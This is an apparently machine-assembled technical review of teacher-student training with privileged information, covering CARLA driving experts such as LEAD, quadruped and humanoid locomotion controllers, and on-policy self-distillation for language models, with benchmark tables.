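| Familiar | Dense | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| New | None | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| New | Regular | 62% | 93% | 99% |
| New | Dense | 39% | 45% | 59% |

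In familiar weather, the student did about as well as its teacher. New weather changes the camera image but not the map, so the student's drop of about 30 points in light traffic is a failure of perception. In dense traffic, even the autopilot failed on four trips in ten, so information hidden from the student cannot have been the main obstacle there.

The student in this experiment shows little sign of an imitation gap. One likely reason is that the teacher had little privileged information by later standards. Its map showed mostly what lay ahead of the car, and because the map was a single snapshot, it included other cars' positions but not their speeds.

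### Behaviour that a camera cannot explain

Later teachers receive more privileged information. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes CARLA experts that know the true motion of every vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian. Some, such as Roach, learned by reinforcement learning, and others are hand-written. PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert that taught several of the best recent students, plans a path through the lane map and brakes when it predicts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of nearby objects.

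In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) identify three mismatches between such experts and their students, the first of which is visibility. If a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van, the expert brakes, but the student's camera shows only the van and an empty road. With the loss that Chen and colleagues used, the student's best prediction is the median of the expert's choices in scenes that look alike. If the expert stops for a hidden pedestrian at 5 vans in 100, the student learns to drive past all 100 at normal speed. A sensible driver with only the camera's view would slow down a little at every van, but the expert never demonstrates this because the simulator state always shows it whether anyone is there.

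The student's uncertainty causes a different problem. An expert that knows the exact speed and acceleration of an oncoming car can safely turn across its path through a very small gap. A student that copies the manoeuvre will crash if it misjudges the speed slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues call the third mismatch "intent asymmetry". The expert follows a detailed route, while the student usually receives one target point somewhere ahead. The student's input may not show why the expert is changing lanes, so the student learns to steer towards the point. When the point was in the next lane, their baseline student steered aggressively towards it regardless of traffic. When the point was behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent.

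### Restricting what the expert may react to

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote PDM-Lite so that its decisions rely more on what the student can sense. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores moving objects outside the camera's view and traffic lights the camera could not capture. A student may never see a speed-limit sign, so the expert drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

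The detailed rules, which Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues give in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, tie braking to visible evidence. The expert stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of the pedestrian's pixels appear in the image. At turns across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles when checking for collisions, so it needs a larger gap and depends less on exact speeds. It also slows down at junctions where the view is poor, using the score

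s = (q / d_max) × (|P_vis| / |P|)

Here q is roughly how far the camera can see, d_max is a maximum distance, and the second fraction is the share of measured points that pass filters for distance, height and object type. The score falls as more of the view is blocked. The speed reductions total at most 1.75 metres per second, so on a 30 km/h street the expert's top speed is still at least 23.7 km/h.

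The changes affect only the expert's choice of speed, so it still plans its path from the simulator's privileged lane map. For the route, Nguyen and colleagues gave the student more information instead of giving the expert less. The student now receives the previous, current and next target points, which enter the network early enough to interact with the sensor data. This is a reasonable fix because a real car's navigation system also has the route.

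CARLA's *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25. The changes had these effects on two benchmarks, Longest6 v2, with routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive, with routes of about 150 m:

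| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Taught by PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Taught by the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Plus earlier use of the target point | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Plus three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Plus more data and sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |

The second row is the cleanest test because the student's design and the amount of data stayed the same. Restricting the expert added over 11 points on the long routes but only 1.4 on the short ones. On both benchmarks, more data, better sensors and a larger network later added more than either kind of alignment.

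The new expert also brakes earlier and drives more slowly in bad weather, so the test does not separate the effect of the matched view from that of greater caution. Bench2Drive's driving score does not penalize slow driving because it leaves out CARLA's speed penalty, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. But the larger gain came on Longest6 v2, where the penalty applies, so slow driving alone is unlikely to explain it.

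The restrictions removed much of the expert's hidden information but barely affected its own scores. It scored 96.8 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for PDM-Lite, and both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. The loss mattered more in the two-door game described earlier, where a teacher without privileged information had to give up some reward to look behind the doors.

### Scores in 2026

Some students now match privileged experts on Bench2Drive. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a system that adds perception tools, controllers and programmed driving skills around an existing driving network. The table compares it with Nguyen and colleagues' best student, TFv6, and with SimLingo, an earlier camera-only student of PDM-Lite. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

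| Driver | Input while driving | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Camera | 85.1 | 67% | 22 |
| TFv6 | Cameras, LiDAR, radar | 95.2 | 87% | 62 |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | Cameras, LiDAR | 97.7 | 93% | 52 |
| PDM-Lite | Simulator state | 97.0 | 92% | 73 |
| LEAD expert | Restricted simulator state | 96.8 | 97% | 73 |

ROSE-Drive's narrow lead over PDM-Lite shows that a privileged expert's score is not an upper limit, because a hand-written expert with perfect information can still choose badly. However, Huang and colleagues used some of the same routes to improve ROSE-Drive. A better test is how their first version did on a new set of Bench2Drive routes, before they made any changes for those routes. That version raised the AutoMoT network's score from 84.3 to 95.1, about level with the LEAD expert's 95.6. ROSE-Drive's training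 also still involves privileged data, since PDM-Lite supplied data for both its perception module and its vision-language model.

Bench2Drive is a forgiving test. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) calls it more of a "training" benchmark, because the students have already driven in the test towns. Each route also contains only one dangerous scenario. A driver that loses 5% of its remaining score in each scenario would score 95 after one and 0.6 after a hundred.

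The Town13 benchmark has routes averaging 12.4 km, with about 100 scenarios each. TFv6 scored 3.5 there without training in the town, while PDM-Lite scored 36.3. On a distance-adjusted version of the score, training in the town raised TFv6 from 4.0 to 14.7, so a large part of its skill depended on knowing the streets. Scores on CARLA's official leaderboard have also been low. The winner of the 2024 challenge scored 6.9 using only sensors (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!*). Nguyen and colleagues identify the winner as SimLingo, which scores 85 on Bench2Drive.

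Drivers that receive exact information also do worse in unfamiliar situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) paired ordinary CARLA routes with altered versions that contained new obstacles or required new behaviour. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the exact positions of objects, succeeded on 85% of the ordinary routes but only 58% of the altered ones. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and LiDAR, fell less, from 79% to 61%. The four strongest learned drivers, including PlanT 2.0, went from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. An extended PDM-Lite succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had given it rules for the new scenarios.

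*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) measured more directly how much exact scene information improves driving. The planner PLUTO scored 64.7 with the simulator's exact scene and 61.4 with features learned from cameras. VAD, a camera-based system, scored 48.8 with the exact scene and 44.3 without it. The distortion, as defined earlier, was therefore only 3 to 5 points. But both planners are weak by current standards, and a planner that often makes bad decisions gains little from better information. The difference may be larger for a planner that could make better use of it.

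### Evidence from real driving data

A score in CARLA is poor evidence about real roads, and Gerstenecker and colleagues state that they do not claim their results transfer. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their simulated data helps on three benchmarks made from recordings of real driving. Adding the data to a camera-only student's training raised its score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark of rare, dangerous events.

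These gains are small but consistent. However, Nguyen and colleagues used only the simulator's perception labels, such as the positions of cars and lanes. They left out the expert's driving decisions because the expert drives in a different style from the humans in the recordings. The results show that simulated data can help a network perceive real streets, but not whether the expert's driving transfers to them.

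*TerraTransfer* (Nguyen et al., 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its teacher received a reconstruction of the scene for each of 1.83 million real video frames, and a student learned to predict the teacher's actions from the camera images. Training did not use the human driver's path. The student then drove in HUGSim, a simulator built from a different set of real recordings, and scored 0.490, against 0.452 for the strongest published alternative. A privileged teacher's decisions can help a student that works from real images, at least inside a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues leave closed-loop tests on real roads to future work, as Chen and colleagues did six years earlier.

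### The case for and against privileged experts

The main argument for privileged experts is that they produce many labels cheaply. Human driving in a simulator is expensive to collect, and a recording of a person gives only one action per frame. A programmed expert can drive for as long as the computers run, and Chen and colleagues' teacher could label every command at once, including in situations too dangerous to stage on a road. Training the student to copy the expert's internal features can also help. On the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, a student called TCP-traj scores 59.9 with this kind of distillation and 49.3 without it.

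The main argument against these easily produced labels is that they can teach the wrong behaviour, as with the hidden pedestrian. They can also describe the scene incorrectly. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's training data leaves parked vehicles unlabelled in all but two towns. A student that learns perception from these labels isn't rewarded for detecting some of the cars in front of it.

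Privileged information can also be hard to remove completely. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), the simulator drew route markers into the camera images, both during data collection and while the student drove. The student thus received part of the map through its camera, and the paper does not claim that the student is free of privileged information.

LEAD is a compromise in which the simulator still supplies the labels but the expert bases more of its decisions on what the student can sense. The student improved and the expert lost almost nothing, which favours this approach over an unrestricted expert. But it takes considerable manual work. Nguyen and colleagues had to write separate rules for pedestrians, emergency vehicles, junctions and weather, and they do not know whether the approach would work for experts that learn their behaviour. They attribute much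 of the remaining gap between student and expert to the small errors that accumulate in plain imitation, and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step. Chen and colleagues got better results by labelling the student's own situations, which supports using DAgger.

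## Walking robots: recovering hidden terrain and forces from body sensors

A walking robot can recover much of what a simulator would have supplied because it touches the ground whose properties its controller needs to know, whereas a car's camera cannot show what is behind a parked van. Lee and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' driving method to the four-legged robot ANYmal. In their version, the teacher learned by reinforcement learning instead of copying an autopilot, and the student had no camera or map.

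### How the student learned from its teacher

The teacher received two sets of numbers. The first, o, contained the command and what the robot can measure or estimate about itself, such as its orientation, speed and joint positions. The second, x, contained 71 numbers from the simulator: the friction, forces and ground heights described earlier, plus the slope under each foot and which parts of each leg were touching something. One small network compressed x into a summary of 64 numbers. Another used o and the summary to choose an action, which set the rhythm of each leg and adjusted where each foot should go.

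The student received o and a history of 100 body readings, covering two seconds. It produced its own summary and action, and training minimised

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and l̄ are the teacher's action and summary, and a and l are the student's. The second term gives the student a direct target for what it has to infer. When Lee and colleagues dropped that term, the student did about as well on slopes and under sideways pushes but succeeded less often on steps.

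Training the student with DAgger took about 4 hours on a desktop computer, after about 12 hours of training for the teacher. The student then ran on the physical robot without further adjustment.

### What slips and delays reveal

A robot can infer little about the ground from a single reading of its body sensors. Just before a foot lands, the joint angles can be much the same above a flat floor and above the edge of a stair. Later readings help tell them apart. If a leg stops short of the position its controller commanded, it has probably hit something. If a foot slides while the leg pushes, the ground is slippery, and if the whole body sags, the robot is probably carrying a load.

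To find out what the student had inferred, Lee and colleagues froze it and trained a separate network to reconstruct the hidden values from its internal signals. On a wet whiteboard, the reconstructed friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped and stayed low during the crossing. It rose again after the robot had been back on normal ground for about two seconds, the length of the student's memory. A 10 kg load, which the student had never carried in training, showed up in the reconstruction as a downward force.

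The student used this information. After its left front foot hit a 16.8 cm step, it lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm, compared with at most 12.9 cm on flat ground, a reflex nobody had programmed. Students with shorter memories failed more often on steps, especially when the hind legs reached them, perhaps because the front foot's collision was no longer in memory. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, a student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less off course than one with only a single reading. On even slopes, memory made little difference.

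*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the terrain slope from a policy's memory as a simulated humanoid climbed stairs without terrain sensors. The stairs had an average slope of about 17 degrees. At the first collision, the reconstructed slope was only 10 degrees. After more contacts, 0.42 seconds later, it had overshot to more than 28 degrees. It moved back toward the true value a second after the collision, once a foot was standing firmly on the first stair.

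A blind robot can infer terrain from its body sensors only after touching it, so it can recover from hitting the first stair but cannot avoid hitting it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot will also walk off a cliff if commanded to.

### Varying the simulator's physics

A student learns to infer friction only if friction varies during training. *Domain randomisation* means repeatedly drawing new values for the simulator's physical quantities, so that the real world resembles one more variation. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for the Unitree A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. They varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the load from 0 to 6 kg and motor strength by 10% in either direction.

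A policy trained with randomisation but no memory cannot identify which variation it is in, so it needs one way of walking that is tolerable in all of them. Kumar and colleagues found such a policy very conservative. A policy with memory can work out roughly which variation it is in and adjust. Privileged information makes this easier to learn, because the simulator has a record of the values it drew and can supply them as the right answers during training.

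Engineers can vary appearance in the same way. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a camera-guided humanoid robot to open doors. On pull doors with lever handles, the policy succeeded 5.0% of the time if surfaces and lighting had stayed the same in training, and 80.8% of the time if both had varied widely.

### Estimating the hidden factors

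Lee and colleagues trained a new policy to imitate the teacher, whereas Kumar and colleagues kept the teacher's policy and replaced only its privileged input. In simulation, an encoder μ turned 17 hidden numbers e (the load and its position, the strength of each motor, friction and local terrain height) into an 8-number vector, z = μ(e). The policy used the robot's current state, its previous action and z to choose the next action. Reinforcement learning trained the encoder and the policy together.

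In the second stage, a network called the adaptation module learned to estimate z from the last half-second of states and actions, by minimising

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the estimate. The robot walked using these estimates while the module was still learning, so the training data included the stumbles that bad estimates cause. On the physical robot, the module updates ẑ 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

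The module does not need to recover friction or mass exactly. Different combinations of physical values can have the same effect on the joints, and the robot does not need to tell them apart if they call for the same response. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version that estimated the physical values themselves, and it did much worse. They tested each method in simulation with three trained policies and 1,000 runs per policy, using slightly wider ranges of physics than in training:

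| Policy | Information during the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | True hidden factors | 76.2% |
| RMA | Estimate of z from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation only | Current state and previous action | 62.4% |
| Estimator of physical values | Estimates of friction, mass and so on | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | Current state and previous action | 52.1% |

Losing the privileged input lowered the score by only 2.7 points, so the recent movements contained nearly all the hidden information that mattered for these tasks. The two ways of withholding information described earlier gave different scores: removing the estimate from a finished policy gave 52.1%, while training a policy without it gave 62.4%.

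RMA's 11-point advantage over domain randomisation is harder to interpret. The randomised policy had no memory, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of privileged training from the benefit of having a history. Kumar and colleagues mention that a single policy trained directly on the history walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation, but they give no score.

### Adding a terrain map that may be wrong

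A robot climbs slowly if it can only detect stairs by hitting them. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore gave ANYmal a terrain map, which the robot builds from laser scanners or depth cameras. Such maps are often wrong because snow can leave blank areas, soft plants look like solid obstacles, and a slipping foot shifts the robot's estimate of its own position, which distorts the map.

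The teacher received the true heights of the ground, while the student received corrupted ones. In 60% of training runs the errors were ordinary, in 30% the map was badly offset, and in 10% the noise was so large that the map was useless. The student's network combined its sources of information through a gate:

b = g(b′) + α ⊙ m

Here b′ is a first summary of the body readings, the map and the student's memory; g is a small network; m contains the map features; and b is the summary the student uses to choose its action. The gate α has a value between 0 and 1 for each map feature, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. If the map conflicts with what the legs encounter, the network can lower α and rely on the body sensors.

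Miki and colleagues tested this with a foam block that looked solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, the foot sank, and the robot's estimate of the ground height fell soon after contact. In another test, with its terrain sensors covered, the robot hit the first of two stairs, raised its estimate of the ground height and climbed them.

The student can still make mistakes because its teacher has better information. When the ground beyond an edge is hidden from the sensors, the student acts as if the surface continues and may step off. Miki and colleagues suggest that a future policy could test uncertain ground with a foot. A student cannot learn this by imitating a teacher that already has the terrain information, just as it cannot learn to look in the two-door game by imitating a teacher that already has the answer.

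Xue and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding reinforcement learning after imitation. Their teacher received the exact position of the door and its handle, so it did not depend on the robot's camera, but the student needed to see the handle. When rewarded for opening the door, the student learned to position itself so that the handle stayed in view, which the teacher had never demonstrated.

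### Tests on physical robots

The main controlled tests on hardware had these results:

| Test | Trials | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: steps with a 10 kg load | 10 per height | Crossed steps up to 13.4 cm | Conventional controller crossed none |
| Kumar and colleagues: 15 cm step down | 5 | 80% | Manufacturer's controller struggled with large steps |
| Kumar and colleagues: uneven foam | 5 | 100% | Manufacturer's controller failed |
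| Miki and colleagues: steps of 12 to 36.5 cm | 10 per height | Reliable up to 30.5 cm | Lee and colleagues' blind controller declined from 20 cm |

Outdoors, Lee and colleagues' robot walked on moss at 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller. Their controller also completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Kumar and colleagues' robot succeeded in all its trials on sand, mud and tall grass, in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials down the stairs of a hiking trail. Miki and colleagues took the ANYmal robot on a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 metres of climbing. It finished in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking guide lists for people. It did not fall, though it needed new batteries and help with a detached shoe.

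These tests are good evidence that the students work outside the simulator, but weak evidence that privileged training was the reason, because none included an equivalent controller trained without it. Lee and colleagues tested such a controller only in simulation, where it could not walk. Kumar and colleagues limited their hardware comparisons to the manufacturer's controller and RMA without its adaptation module, to avoid damaging the robot. Miki and colleagues' comparison mostly measures the value of the terrain map, since both controllers had privileged teachers.

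The numbers of trials are also small. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which the ANYmal-D robot crossed a step 100 times with each of three separately trained policies per method. All the policies came from the same teacher–student procedure, and the methods differed only in which situations they prioritised during training. The robot's lower legs struck the step in an average of 10.7 of 100 crossings with the new method and 25.7 with the standard one. The standard method's results varied between its three policies with a standard deviation of 9.1, so one policy's result may be a poor estimate of a method's performance.

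Xue and colleagues' robot opened doors on its own in 83% of real-world attempts. When people controlled the same robot through a virtual-reality headset, experts succeeded in 80% of attempts and beginners in 60%. This comparison doesn't show how the robot would perform against a person opening a door by hand.

### Teacher–student training against direct training

The strongest evidence that a teacher helps comes from simulations by Lee and colleagues. They trained the same student network five times with a teacher and five times without one, using the reward they had used to train the teacher. Without a teacher, the network did not even learn to balance. But the experiment used one algorithm and a limited training time, and more recent work shows that training without a teacher can succeed.

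*Athena-WBC* (2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated 80 kg humanoid that has to copy recorded human movements. A policy trained directly succeeded on 98.18% of unfamiliar movements and 91.81% of a harder set. A student with the same inputs and one privileged teacher did better, mainly on the harder set, with 98.75% and 94.63%. Direct training without the penalties for jerky motion did better still, with 99.46% and 95.33%, but the resulting policy was too jerky for a real robot. A weak result from direct training can therefore come from the reward rather than from missing information.

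In the same experiments, one student learned from three teachers, each supplying the answers for the movements it performed best. The student succeeded on 98.76% of movements in the full training set, while two of its teachers reached 99.13% and 99.22%. It outperformed those two teachers on movements that demand good balance, succeeding on 94.73%, because it could combine the strengths of different teachers. Giving the teacher more privileged information raised the student's success on the harder set of new movements only from 87.75% to 87.84%.

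Other recent humanoid studies support this. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a simulated robot trained directly reproduced several kinds of walking and turning, but consistently less accurately than one trained with a teacher. *CWI* (2026) found that combining imitation with reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. *MuGen* (2026) warns that students often lose some of their teachers' ability because they lack the privileged information.

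Engineers can also use that information without a separate teacher, through an asymmetric critic or by training the policy to predict hidden quantities as it learns. Pan and colleagues trained a humanoid's policy in a single stage, with the extra task of reconstructing the robot's speed, clean sensor readings and the shape of the ground from the policy's memory. Its highest average terrain level in training was 5.54, compared with 4.15 for a blind policy without memory and 5.89 for a policy that received the terrain heights. Performance fell clearly when they removed the reconstruction task but kept the memory, so memory alone does not explain the gain. They did not compare their method with two-stage training, and they report successful stair climbs by two physical robots without giving success rates.

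Privileged information can also make the first stage of training easier. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), the successful controller trained first with perfect terrain data, then with sensor errors and more kinds of terrain. A controller trained with sensor errors from the start could not solve the hardest levels.

Sometimes researchers use a teacher only to save computing time and memory. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) reports that training a student directly was possible, but simulating its mapping system halved the speed and needed much more memory. Teacher-student training remains common, often combined with reinforcement learning. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) trains a privileged teacher for a four-legged robot that crosses obstacles, then trains a camera-based student with both DAgger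 and reinforcement learning. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that neither approach is best for every environment.

### Missing information and wrong physics

A robot can fail in the real world because it lacks information its teacher had, or because it learned the wrong physics from the simulator. Comparing scores on the same task helps separate these causes. If the student scores lower than the teacher in simulation, the gap comes from missing information and imperfect imitation. Any further drop on the physical robot comes from errors in the simulator, including errors in how it represents the sensors. Kumar and colleagues report simulation scores of 76.2% for the teacher and 73.5% for the student, but they tested the physical robot on different tasks, so the size of the further drop is unknown.

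The blind robot that hits the first stair and the robot that steps off a hidden edge both lack information. Better sensors would help both, and so might a policy that learns to look or probe. Removing privileged inputs before the test reveals such failures in the simulator, because the student then has to walk without them there, as it does in the real world.

Comparing the student with its teacher does not reveal errors in the simulated physics, because those errors affect both. Miki and colleagues first built simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which made the vertical faces slope slightly. The policy learned to exploit the slope and then did badly on real stairs. More information about the terrain would not have prevented this, because it would have described the wrong stairs. The researchers solved the problem by building the stairs from boxes. *Distillation-PPO* (2025) points out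 that a student trained only to imitate cannot correct errors its teacher learned from the simulator.

Errors can also come from the way a simulator calculates motion. *Around the World* (2026) describes a 270-gram robot whose lower legs weigh about a gram each. One simulator could not correctly calculate motor forces and ground contact for such light parts. The researchers found the error by running the same controller in other simulators before using the robot, and they changed how the simulated motors worked.

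Domain randomisation covers some errors in a simulator's physics, but only for the quantities engineers choose to vary and within the ranges they set. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a policy trained with ordinary randomisation succeeded in 94.1% of simulated runs inside its training ranges and 89.5% outside them. If the real joints are springy and the simulator has no springs, varying friction and damping cannot fully reproduce the springiness. The researchers therefore used a neural network to disturb the joint forces during training, as a substitute for effects they had not modelled.

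*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists idealised motors and hard, flat ground among the main causes of failure, and notes that policies trained on such ground can fail on carpet or grass. But Lee and colleagues' robot walked through mud and snow, and Kumar and colleagues' robot crossed sand and a foam mattress, after training only on rigid ground. Both robots had four legs, which probably left more room for error, and both had trained on uneven and slippery surfaces. A foot that sinks or slides may produce joint readings like those from training, so adapting to hidden factors can make up for some errors in the simulated physics.

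When it cannot, the simulator or the policy has to change. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) trains a teacher, a student and a model of the robot's motion together to prepare for adapting the policy to real dynamics. Another option is to adjust the simulator to match recordings of the robot, but the recordings have to be useful. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the humanoid Digit fell when it tried to walk backward, so the researchers had no valid examples of backward walking. Their method could not find simulator settings that reproduced the fall.

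## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that has seen the answer

A walking robot can infer friction when its foot slips, but a student language model working on a mathematics problem gets no such clue to the worked solution in its teacher's prompt. A sufficiently capable student could still derive the solution, because it follows from the problem. Seeing the solution lets the teacher skip the reasoning that the student has to learn.

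Developers usually train language models on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. It gives the same credit to every token (word fragment) in an answer, so training discourages a sound step in a failed solution as much as the mistake. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

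A stronger model could score each token separately, but the developers would need to have and run one. *On-policy self-distillation* instead uses a copy of the student that has extra information. Two groups proposed it independently within days of each other in January 2026.

### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version OPSD. Each training step has four parts:

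1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The teacher keeps the original weights.

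"On-policy" means that the attempts come from the student, as in DAgger.

Let x be the problem, y\* the solution and ŷ the student's attempt, which has N tokens. The loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

Here p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v given x, y\* and the attempt up to position n, and p_S(v) is the student's probability given only x and the same part of the attempt. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier.

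Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the student has written "6 × 2 + 2 =". For simplicity, let there be only three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the loss | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

The loss at this position is 0.37. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the field, shows that the gradient for each token's raw score is proportional to p_S − p_T. Training therefore raises the score of "14" in proportion to 0.40 and lowers the scores of "12" and "Wait" in proportion to 0.25 and 0.15. The last column assumes a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores. "Wait" loses probability because a teacher with the answer in its prompt has little need to stop and check.

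Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as connectives, often produced larger differences than numbers and operators. They therefore capped each term in the sum, which kept performance from collapsing during training. But Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) point out in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that a capped term no longer raises the probability of its token. With the usual cap of 0.05, the update in the example would slightly lower the probability of "14". In their measurements, the cap removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss.

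Hossain and colleagues also prove that the averaging result from the two-door game applies here, where the average is over the solutions the teacher might have had.

### First results

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer directly or write a long passage of "thinking" first. In training, the student answered directly while the teacher was in thinking mode. In the main tests, the student was also in thinking mode. The scores below are average percentages on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

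| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, best | OPSD, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

Only the smallest model improved much. The "best" columns use the highest scores reached during training. At the end of training, the 4B model was only 0.2 points above where it started. OPSD's clearer advantage is that it needs less text. It used one short attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. That does not necessarily save computing time. Robert and Qader cite an equal-budget comparison in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

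*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the other founding method, SDPO. Its teacher needs no written solution. On a coding problem, the student writes a program, a computer runs it, and the teacher scores the program again after reading the error messages. The teacher may also receive a successful attempt from the same batch. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's instead of staying fixed.

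SDPO's reported accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, was 7.6% higher than GRPO's. However, the model had trained on the same problems. Half of each problem's test cases were missing in training, but the problems themselves were not new. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into two halves and trained on one of them. After 200 training steps, accuracy had changed by these numbers of points:

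| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

A program that passes some of a problem's tests usually passes the rest, so passing new tests for the same problem is weak evidence that the model can solve a new one. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead over GRPO on the training problems, but GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps on both Qwen models. SDPO also left Qwen3-14B writing fewer distinct programs per problem, which suggests memorisation.

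Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its accuracy on new chemistry questions from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But the model's average accuracy in the four areas it had not trained on fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 points with GRPO.

### Agents that learn from a stronger agent's actions

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) applied privileged teaching to agents that complete long tasks by calling software tools. Because companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models but show the actions, the researchers used only the actions from successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, as privileged information. The teacher received either the full tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a hint that the small model had written after reading the run.

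Their method, π-Distill, trains teacher and student together as one network with shared weights. The teacher attempts each task with the extra information, and training maximises

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student

J_teacher and J_student both reward success in the teacher's attempts and penalise divergence between teacher and student. J_teacher adjusts how the network acts with the extra information, and J_student adjusts how it acts without it. The penalty favours solutions that the student might also have produced, so it has some of the same effect as restricting the teacher. The researchers also tested a variant in which the student makes the attempts. They call it OPSD, the same name as Zhao and colleagues' method, but it includes a reward for success, which that method does not.

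The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent of tasks or constraints satisfied, were:

| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| OPSD with reward | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
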